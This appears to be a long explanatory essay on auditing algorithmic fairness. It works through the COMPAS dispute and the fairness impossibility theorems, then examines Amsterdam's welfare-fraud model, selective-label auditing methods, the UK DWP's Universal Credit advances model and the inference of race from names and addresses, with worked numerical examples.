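These measures became famous through a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. (The confusion matrix in the first section uses COMPAS scores for 7,214 defendants.) In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded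 that the score was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend. Other researchers defended the score because it was calibrated.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that ProPublica and its critics were both factually correct. The score was approximately calibrated, and the two groups had similar hit rates at cut-offs of 4 or higher. Their false positive and false negative rates differed across the range of cut-offs, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred to its choice of 4. Chouldechova then showed that if the hit rates were equal, some difference in error rates was unavoidable, because the data recorded reoffending by 51% of the Black defendants and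 39% of the white defendants.

### Why the measures conflict

Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate and PPV its hit rate ("positive predictive value"). The system correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)FPR. Since a share PPV of the flags are right and 1 − PPV are wrong, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one. So

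(1 − *p*)FPR = *p*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. Take a hit rate of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups:

| Out of 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
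| Have the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 93 |
| Do not have the property | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Each group has two wrong flags for every three right ones. Group A has more right flags, so it also has more wrong ones. Because it has fewer people who could be wrongly flagged, its false positive rate is higher.

If a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.6 extra months, compared with 1.4 months in group B. Chouldechova uses a similar calculation to show that a score with equal hit rates can still harm one group more.

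With equal hit rates and false negative rates for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. In Amsterdam, Dutch applicants had a false positive rate of about 26%, which is also what they would have had if the model's hit rate and false negative rate for them had matched those for non-Dutch applicants. The gap in false positive rates there was therefore about as large as the labelled base rates would have required, so the accuracy of those labels matters even more.

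A separate proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, applies to scores without any cut-off. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups, in the sense that it matches the true share at each score. Suppose also that people without the property have the same average score *x* in both groups, and people with it have the same average score *y*. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so

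*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*).

Since *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, *p* must be too. The only exception is a perfect score, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the fraction on the right is 0/0 and does not constrain *p*.

Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. The share of a group that receives a positive decision is FPR + *p*(1 − FNR − FPR), where *p* is the group's base rate. If the error rates are equal, the selection rates therefore differ whenever the base rates do, unless 1 − FNR equals FPR, in which case the system is no better than choosing at random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers would repay on time. In both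 groups, the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Its selection rates and error rates are therefore equal across the groups, but selecting 30% of applicants at random would be expected to give the same rates.

Suppose the bank buys a better model, which selects 70% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups. The model then selects about 37% of experienced workers and 25% of young workers. The impact ratio is 0.68, so the model fails the four-fifths rule even though its error rates are the same for both groups. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before relying on selection rates. This seems sensible, although the auditor needs trustworthy labels to check them.

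Before COMPAS, researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had shown that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026).

### What the theorems leave open

Chouldechova showed that if base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, two groups cannot match on all three of hit rate, false positive rate and false negative rate. (The result excludes useless systems, such as one that flags nobody or is wrong every time.) The formula doesn't determine how large the remaining differences must be in general, or imply that reducing one difference always increases another.

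The second claim, that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, is wrong. Lighthouse Reports makes this claim, comparing the problem to a game of "whack a mole", but groups A and B provide a counterexample. Suppose better information raises the hit rate from 60% to 80% in both groups and leaves the false negative rate at 30%. The false positive rates fall from 47% and 12% to 17.5% and 4.4%, so the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to 13. The two groups still have equal hit rates and equal false negative rates, and the gap in selection rates shrinks too.

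Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the relationship more exactly. They assume a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They then add up three differences between the groups: miscalibration, the gap in average scores among people with the property, and the gap among people without it. Each difference is weighted by how many people it affects and how well both groups are represented among them. The total always equals

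mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the property − its share of people without it).

The second factor depends only on the population, so improving accuracy reduces the total. In the example, if the groups are the same size, raising the hit rate to 80% reduces the total by about a quarter. (If a system only flags people, the identity uses the overall share of flagged people who have the property as each flagged person's score, and the overall share of unflagged people who have it as each unflagged person's score.) Changes to a model that don't affect its accuracy leave the total the same, and changes that reduce accuracy increase it. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard bias-reduction methods to the COMPAS data, the methods tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase both another kind and the total.

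Even at a fixed level of accuracy, though, two gaps can shrink together. The differences in the total can be positive or negative, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. If one gap contributes +5 and another −3, a designer could reduce them to +2 and zero without changing the total. The total can therefore be small even when the gaps are large.

In Amsterdam's first model, non-Dutch applicants had a higher hit rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than Dutch applicants. Among unflagged applicants, 52% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, compared with 40% of Dutch applicants. All four differences have the same sign in Elzayn and Goldin's identity, so they add up instead of cancelling out, and the weighted total could fall only if the model became more accurate. Lighthouse Reports's claim was therefore closer to the truth for Amsterdam than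 for fairness in general.

Some of the conflicts also depend on the outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give an example where the outcome is an amount and there is no conflict. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a model's only input is whether a person's income is above 50. It predicts 75 for people above 50 and 25 for everyone else. One group makes up 90% of the people above 50 and 10% of those below, and its members' incomes are spread evenly within each half. People with the same prediction then have the same average income in both groups, and people with the same income receive the same prediction. The model is fair by both standards, although it is imprecise and the groups' average incomes differ.

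Exact equality may also be unnecessary. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, likewise found that the impossibility weakens smoothly as the requirements are relaxed. Using calculations and five real datasets, Bell and colleagues found that many models could keep differences in hit rates, false positive rates and false negative rates within a small margin, even when base rates differed moderately. Doing so was often easier when the system could select only a few people.

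Suppose the base rates in two groups are 50% and 40%. With hit rates of 75% and 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, the false positive rates are 23.3% and 20%. The groups then differ by 5 percentage points or less on all three measures. If the second base rate were 20%, the same hit rates and false negative rate would give false positive rates of 23.3% and 7.5%. The acceptable difference depends on the consequences. Among 100,000 people in each group who should not be flagged, a gap of 3.3 points means about 3,300 more wrongful investigations in the first group.

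Another approach is to apply different standards to the scores and to the decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a result by Reich and Vijaykumar that scores can be calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and the property is present in 50% of group A and 20% of group B. In group A, 500 people score 0.8 and 500 score 0.2. In group B, 320 score 0.5 and 680 score about 0.06. The scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.4 gives both groups false positive and false negative rates of 20%. The hit rates still differ, at 80% for group A and 50% for group B, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

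The same paper also drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. People may respond to a rule, for instance by filling in a form more carefully if they expect someone to check it. The paper proves that in such cases a rule can equalise both hit rates and error rates, even if the groups face different costs. However, a welfare office would need to know how people will respond before it could design such a rule.

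Passing several tests does not prove that a model is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. I think this is less alarming than it sounds, because their theorem counts any measurable difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, whether or not it harms anyone. They also show that a well-chosen list leaves less room for differences as it gets longer, though an auditor still has to decide which differences matter.

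### What happened in Amsterdam

The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

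Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which showed the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The city then reweighted the training data so that some cases counted more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants are labelled "investigation worthy". If each non-Western case with that label counts as 0.83 of a case and each one without it counts as 1.25, both kinds add up to about 50. Swapping the two weights for Western applicants gives the same totals, so the model no longer learns that one group has a higher base rate. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, and in further tests the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly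 flagged became almost equal.

Reweighting substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups such as migrant women.

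The reweighted model still seemed better than the caseworkers, with internal tests showing a 20% improvement in accuracy. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the entry now lists the system as out of use.

In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot from June to August, and the register from April to July.) The bias reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

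The cut-off is probably part of the explanation. More than half of the cases in the model's training data were labelled as worth investigating, so the model may have overestimated how common such cases were among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but that the cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance may have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would give a *z* of only 1.4. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, *z* would be 2.1, which chance would produce less often. The reweighting may also have corrected for a difference that existed in the training data but not among new applicants. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate differently for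 each group, the base rates in those files would not match the rates among applicants, and the correction would have made the model too lenient towards non-Western applicants. The pilot's results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

It is also unclear how the model compared with caseworkers on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible.

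In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city abandoned the project altogether in autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

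De Zwart concluded that the city should never have tried to predict people's behaviour this way, however carefully it tested the model. In March 2022, before the pilot began, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had also asked the city to stop. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Both criticisms can be right, because the pilot gave the city good reason not to use this model but no evidence that the caseworkers had become any fairer. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

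## Finding errors when the truth is known only for some cases

When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. When a fraud model doesn't flag a benefit claim, investigators usually don't check it, so a successful fraud looks like an honest claim in the office's records. In both cases, the truth is known only for people whom the system or an official chose to accept or examine, a problem researchers call selective labels. It hides false negatives, which here are the good borrowers the bank turned away and the frauds the model missed.

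Suppose a welfare office receives 100,000 claims. Its model flags 5,000 of them, and investigators find that 1,500 of those are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Not flagged | unknown | unknown |

The hit rate is 30%, but the office can't calculate the false negative rate or the false positive rate, because both depend on the bottom row. It could raise its hit rate by flagging only the most obvious cases, but the extra fraud it missed would not appear in its records.

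### Outcome tests

An auditor can still compare hit rates between groups, since these depend only on flagged cases. Economists call this comparison an outcome test and usually credit the idea to Gary Becker. Suppose investigators want strong evidence before they open a case against anyone in group A, but act on slight suspicions about group B. Their cases against B will then find fraud less often, so a low hit rate can be a sign that investigators suspect a group too readily. With loans, the sign is a higher repayment rate in one group, since the bank may have demanded more of those borrowers.

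A hit rate is an average over everyone flagged, but a difference in standards affects only people near the cut-off. Suppose a system flags everyone whose risk of fraud is at least 50%. It flags 200 people in each group, some with a risk of 55% and others with a risk of 95%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 55% risk | 25 | 175 |
| Flagged at 95% risk | 175 | 25 |
| Expected number of correct flags | 180 | 120 |
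| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |

The system used the same cut-off for everybody, but an outcome test would suggest that it flags members of group B on weaker evidence, because more of group A's flagged members are far above the cut-off, as in the earlier example of a calibrated score. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. For the same reason, the lower hit rate for Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's first model, which also used a single cut-off, does not prove that the city held them to a different standard.

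Equal hit rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose an office flags members of group A once their risk reaches 50% and members of group B once it reaches 30%. In A it flags 100 people with a risk of 60% and 100 with a risk of 80%. In B it flags 50 people with a risk of 40% and 150 with a risk of 80%. Both hit rates are 70%, although the office would not have flagged those 50 people if they had belonged to A. If the other 150 people in B had a risk of 90%, B's hit rate would be 77.5%, and the outcome test would wrongly suggest bias against A.

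The auditor needs the hit rate of people just above the cut-off in each group. When officials decide by judgment, nobody knows which cases were close. A model stores a score for each person, so the auditor can compare flagged people with scores slightly above the cut-off. If the hit rates still differ, the same score means different things in the two groups. But this leaves few cases. With 50 people from each group and hit rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points. The comparison also provides no information about people the model did not flag.

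### Random control samples

The most reliable way to fill in the bottom row is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose the welfare office checks 1,000 of its 95,000 unflagged claims and finds 20 frauds, or 2%. That suggests about 1,900 frauds among all the unflagged claims. The model would then have missed 1,900 of 3,400 frauds, a false negative rate of 56%, and wrongly flagged 3,500 of 96,600 honest claimants, a false positive rate of 3.6%.

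The office has to weight each control case by 95, because it represents 95 claims. Pooling all 6,000 investigations without weights would give an estimated fraud rate of 25% instead of 3.4%. The estimates are also quite uncertain, because the control sample contains so few frauds. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% fraud rate in that sample runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, which puts the false negative rate between 42% and 64%. If group B makes up a tenth of the sample, the office would expect to find only two frauds in that group, too few for any comparison, so it would have to sample more heavily from B and adjust the weights.

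This method assumes that an investigation reveals the truth and that investigators treat control cases like any other. If they know that a case is only a control, they may look less hard and find less. People who fail to respond can also distort the results. The method also requires the office in this example to investigate 980 honest people whom the model had cleared, and it would require a bank to lend to some applicants it expects to default. Either organisation can reduce this burden by sampling the most clear-cut cases less often, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the organisation records that chance.

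The Department for Work and Pensions already uses random samples to measure fraud and error in British benefits. It samples five or six benefits a year, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits government departments. In 2025–26 the department's sampling covered 91% of benefit spending.

A comparison with such a sample can still mislead if the two sets of investigators count different things as errors. NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that a DWP programme to review claims at risk of error found mistakes in 20% of them in 2024–25, compared with 24% in the department's random sample. The lower rate does not show that the programme chose claims less well than random selection would have, because the random sample counted any error of 10p or more, while the reviewers were looking for larger ones. At the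 Public Accounts Committee hearing transcribed in *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Neil Couling, who leads DWP's work on fraud, said that the share of reviewed claims found to contain mistakes had since reached about 28%.

### Lenient and strict officials

Assigning cases to officials at random, as with the US asylum judges, can sometimes substitute for a control sample because each official receives a similar mix. A strict official then examines people whom a lenient colleague would have left alone. Suppose two officials each receive 1,000 claims from each group.

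| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient official | 60 frauds in 100 investigations | 40 frauds in 100 investigations |
| Strict official | 90 frauds in 200 investigations | 70 frauds in 200 investigations |
| Difference | 30 frauds in 100 investigations | 30 frauds in 100 investigations |

Group A has the higher hit rate with both officials, so by an outcome test both would appear too quick to suspect B. Yet the strict official's extra investigations succeeded 30% of the time in both groups. Those extra cases are the ones near the cut-off, so comparing their success rates avoids infra-marginality.

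Comparing the results of a strict official and a lenient one works only if the strict official investigates everyone the lenient one would have investigated, plus others. If one official distrusts self-employed people and the other distrusts students, subtracting one set of results from the other compares different kinds of people. The two officials must also be equally good at finding fraud, and cases must be assigned to them at random in practice, which doesn't happen if managers give experienced officials the harder files.

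A bank can also use a lenient loan officer's records to test a stricter lending rule. Suppose the officer approves 90% of a random set of applicants, and the bank wants to test a model that would approve 60%. The bank can have the model reject the riskiest third of her borrowers and see how many of the others defaulted. It doesn't know whether the applicants she refused would have repaid, so it has to assume that the model would have refused them too.

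An automated system usually applies one cut-off to every case, so it has no lenient and strict versions. An agency can vary the cut-off by lowering it for a randomly chosen share of cases, say from 0.5 to 0.4. It will then learn about people who score between those values, but not about those who score below 0.4.

### Threshold tests and bounds

Without random variation, an auditor can try to infer the cut-off from the selection rate and the hit rate together. This is the idea behind a threshold test. In a very simple version, the auditor assumes that risk in each group is spread evenly between zero and some maximum *m*. If the system flags everyone above a cut-off *t*, the share flagged is *s* = (*m* − *t*)/*m*, and the hit rate is halfway between the cut-off and the maximum, *h* = (*m* + *t*)/2. Solving these gives

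*m* = 2*h*/(2 − *s*) and *t* = *m*(1 − *s*).

Suppose the system flags 20% of group A with a hit rate of 45%, and 50% of group B with a hit rate of 60%. The formulas give a maximum risk of 50% for group A and 80% for group B, but the same cut-off of 40% for both groups. A single cut-off could therefore have produced the differences in both rates.

But the answer depends on the assumed shape. If a fifth of group A had a risk of 45% and everyone else had a risk of 5%, any cut-off between those two figures would produce the same data. Threshold tests used in research reduce this problem by allowing more flexible shapes and combining figures from many offices, but they still rely on assumptions about people nobody examined.

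Bounds avoid such assumptions by giving a range that covers every possibility. In the example of 100,000 claims, the 95,000 unflagged ones could all be honest or all be fraudulent, so the false negative rate is between zero and 98%. Outside information can narrow this range. If a separate survey shows that no more than 4% of all claims are fraudulent, there are at most 4,000 frauds. The model caught 1,500, so its false negative rate is at most 62.5%.

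The same survey would give the false positive rate almost exactly. At least 96,000 claimants are honest, and the model wrongly flagged 3,500 people, so the rate is between 3.55% and 3.65%. When fraud is rare, nearly everyone is honest, so even without a control sample an auditor can estimate quite well how often the model flags honest people, though finding the missed fraud is much harder.

### The UK's advances model

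The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model with a control sample. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can request an advance if they can't wait for their first payment. In 2024–25 the department paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Advances had been an easy target for fraud, and the National Audit Office had earlier found around 100,000 fraudulent claims over 18 months, worth £100–150 million, according to a letter by the department's top official, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*.

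Since May 2022 a model has scored requests for Universal Credit advances before payment. It sends those it rates as high risk to a caseworker, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines the advance. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, the model was trained on the outcomes of past requests. The department withheld most of the other technical details, including how many requests the model flags.

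Caseworkers also receive some randomly chosen requests that the model rated low risk, which serve as controls. They do not see a risk rating, and nobody tells them that a request came from the model. This should make them less likely to assume that every request is suspicious, though how well it works depends on how common the controls are, which the department has not disclosed.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, gives the detailed results. For each group, DWP calculated the share of requests that the model referred as high risk and the hit rate, which is the share of those referrals in which the caseworker declined payment. It then divided each rate by that of the largest comparable group. Adapting the four-fifths rule, DWP called a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

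| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
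| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every ratio differs significantly from 1 except the hit-rate ratio for non-UK nationals. People aged 66 and over made 0.1% of the requests, so DWP advises caution about the figures for this group. DWP treats age as the only protected characteristic in the table, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

### Reading the two ratios

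DWP treated a result as good if both ratios were above 1 or both were below 1. It reasoned that the model was then referring a group's requests at a rate consistent with how common fraud was among them. This doesn't follow, because a hit rate measures fraud among referrals, not among all requests. Suppose fraud occurs in 10% of one group's requests and 5% of another's, and a perfect model refers every fraudulent request and no others. The ratio of referral rates is 2 and the ratio of hit rates is 1, so the model would fail this check.

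Couples show the opposite problem. The model referred them almost as often as single claimants, but those referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. DWP counted this as a good result because both ratios are below 1, but by the usual logic of an outcome test it is a warning sign. If more than about 21% of the referrals of single claimants were correct, the model wrongly referred a larger share of couples than of single claimants. DWP published only the ratios, not the hit rates, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

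The results for older claimants look worse, and DWP conceded that they suggest the model is not working as well as expected. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as people aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 58% as likely to be correct. Infra-marginality could explain some of this, if most of the older people referred had scores just above the cut-off. DWP could check by comparing hit rates among people of different ages with the same score.

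The roughly equal hit rates give no sign that the model refers non-UK nationals on weaker evidence, although infra-marginality means they don't rule it out either. But they do mean that wrong referrals were also about 2.3 times as common among non-UK nationals. Most requests are honest (DWP puts losses from fraud and error in advances at no more than £60 million), so an honest non-UK applicant was roughly 2.3 times as likely as an honest UK applicant to face a check.

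All these hit rates are calculated by treating the caseworker's decision as the truth. Referring an honest claimant who could not produce the right document therefore counts as correct if the caseworker declined the advance.

### "Minimal concerns"

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact" on legitimate claimants, and kept using the model while promising to retrain it. It pointed out that a person makes every decision. It also found that the median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and a caseworker approved, compared with none for requests that no fraud control had picked out. The median is reasonable evidence about the typical case, but it does not capture the longest delays, and it leaves out honest people whose requests a caseworker wrongly declined.

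From the same figures, the NAO concluded that the model was "over-referring" non-UK nationals and claimants aged 45 and over. It added that these groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims. The term "over-referring" fits the older claimants well. The NAO is also right that non-UK nationals carried an unequal burden, but equal hit rates cannot show that the model referred too many of them relative to the amount of fraud.

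At the hearing in December 2025, Couling told the Public Accounts Committee that people had misunderstood the fairness assessment, which he had renamed an "effectiveness assessment". He argued that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for instance by claiming to be disabled to get more money, so a model that finds them will seem to target disabled people. This can happen, but the published figures show that this model referred people who reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as others. (A reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.) A wrong referral also burdens honest members of a group just as much when fraudsters pretend to belong to it.

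Couling explained the results for older people by saying that pensioners normally cannot get Universal Credit unless they have a younger partner, and the model picks out these unusual but legitimate claims. Sarah Olney, a committee member, objected that the problem started at age 45, well below pension age. Couling replied that some pensioners have much younger partners. That may account for part of the pattern, but the model referred couples less often than single people overall. DWP could test his explanation by calculating the rates for older couples and older single people separately.

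Others question whether the model is worth having. According to Schofield, it led to about 7,000 rejections in three years and directly saved less than £5 million, while DWP's wider controls prevented much more fraud. The committee's chair asked how the department knew the model was good value without an estimate of its cost. A critic quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* noted that DWP justifies the model as necessary and proportionate partly by citing the size of the fraud and the model's effectiveness. Both arguments are weaker if the model saves so little.

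The most favourable outside verdict came from the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who settled in the UK before Brexit took full effect. The IMA closed its inquiry on 6 August 2026 without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP showed IMA staff classified information, which assured them that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA concluded that the model put these citizens at no increased risk of disadvantage.

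The IMA may have seen good evidence for this, but the reason it gave in public is weak. Other inputs can act as proxies for nationality even when the model is not given it, and the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. European citizens could differ from other non-UK nationals, but DWP's assessment did not report them separately.

It is also unclear whether retraining helped. Couling said in December 2025 that the work was still going on. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, concerns an "effectiveness assessment" of the model, which suggests the department had done a new one. This does not show that the assessment covered a retrained model or that the gaps had narrowed. The IMA's decision four weeks later cites only the 2025 assessment.

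In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". DWP evidently does not count a caseworker's review of an advance as a fraud investigation.

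### What the control cases could reveal

DWP says it uses the low-risk control cases partly to monitor false negatives, but the only result it published from them is that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It calculated this by dividing the hit rate among high-risk requests by the fraud rate in a sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions".

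If that phrase means half of each, the figure is impossible without further weighting. If *h* is the rate of fraud among high-risk requests and *l* the rate among low-risk ones, the rate in the combined sample is (*h* + *l*)/2, and *h* divided by that can't exceed 2, even if the low-risk requests contain no fraud. Perhaps DWP drew the same percentage of requests from each category, so that the sample resembled requests as a whole. DWP could settle this by publishing the number of cases in each category and how it weighted them.

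If the sample did resemble all requests, the share of fraud that the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. DWP keeps the share flagged secret, but its table implies an upper limit. People aged 66 and over had a referral rate 49.24 times that of people aged 35 to 44. No group's rate can exceed 100%, so the rate for the younger group was at most 2%. By the same calculation, the rate for people aged 55 to 65 was at most 5.7%, and every other age group under 66 had a lower one. Overall, the model therefore flagged less than 6% of requests and caught at most about 17% of the fraud, even though it was nearly three times as good as chance.

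Control cases could also show whether non-UK nationals were over-referred, as the NAO believes. The figures imply that the model correctly referred about 2.2 times as large a share of requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals (2.27 × 0.97). If fraud was also 2.2 times as common among non-UK nationals' requests, the model caught the same share of it in both groups. If fraud was equally common in both groups, the model caught a much larger share of it among non-UK nationals. The published ratios fit both possibilities. To tell which is true, DWP needs to know how often low-risk requests from each group were fraudulent.

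Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random sampling to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, and infers the level from wider statistics. The existing control sample could provide an estimate if DWP recorded each request's chance of selection, but it may be too small to give separate results by age or nationality. DWP could combine several years of cases or sample some groups more heavily.

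The control cases may also help when DWP retrains the model. If the model learns mostly from the outcomes of requests that it or another fraud control selected, it could keep missing the same kinds of fraud, as with the police patrols that find crime only where they go. Control cases would add some evidence about the other requests, provided DWP includes them in the training data and gives them enough weight.

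DWP is testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP has better data for this model because its annual fraud statistics already use a random sample of about 20,000 cases. Before using the model to select claims, DWP could run it on the Universal Credit claims in that sample to estimate how much error it would miss in each group.

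## Auditing with missing group data and small groups

A random sample can show how often a system is wrong in each group only if the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. Many organisations never ask people for this information. The US tax authority, the IRS, does not collect data on taxpayers' race, and about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics study had no recorded race. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that the law often forbids collecting this information, to prevent direct discrimination. Such a ban also makes discrimination through proxies harder to find.

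The best remedy for missing group data is to invite a random sample of people to state their race or disability. An auditor can also link the files to another agency's records. The EU's AI Act contains an exception that lets some developers use such sensitive data to look for bias. Auditors have little alternative to these methods for disability, because a name and address reveal almost nothing about it, but American auditors often make an informed guess about race.

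### Inferring race from a name and an address

The usual method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines a group's share of the population with census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. For Black and non-Black people, Bayes' rule gives

odds of being Black = population odds × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio.

The surname ratio is the share of Black people who have the surname divided by the share of other people who have it. The neighbourhood ratio is the share of Black people who live in the neighbourhood divided by the share of other people who live there.

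Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a random person is Black are 12 to 88. A woman's surname is four times as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are three times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black become 12 × 4 × 3 to 88, or 144 to 88, which is a probability of 62%. The surname alone would have given 35%. A newer version of the method adds first names. If hers is half as common among Black people as among others, the odds fall to 72 to 88 and the probability to 45%.

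Multiplying the ratios is correct only if names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each race. They are slightly related, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. An auditor should therefore check the probabilities on people whose race is known. Among those given a 62% probability of being Black, about 62% should be Black.

### How wrong guesses distort the gap

Even accurate probabilities can give the wrong gap. Suppose 1,000 people each have an 80% probability of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 20% probability. A system flags 90 people in the first set and 60 in the second. There are at least three ways to estimate the flag rates by race:

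| Method | Black | Not Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone above 50% as Black | 9.0% | 6.0% | 3.0 points |
| Weight each person by the probability | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.8 points |
| Draw a line through the two flag rates and extend it to 0% and 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0 points |

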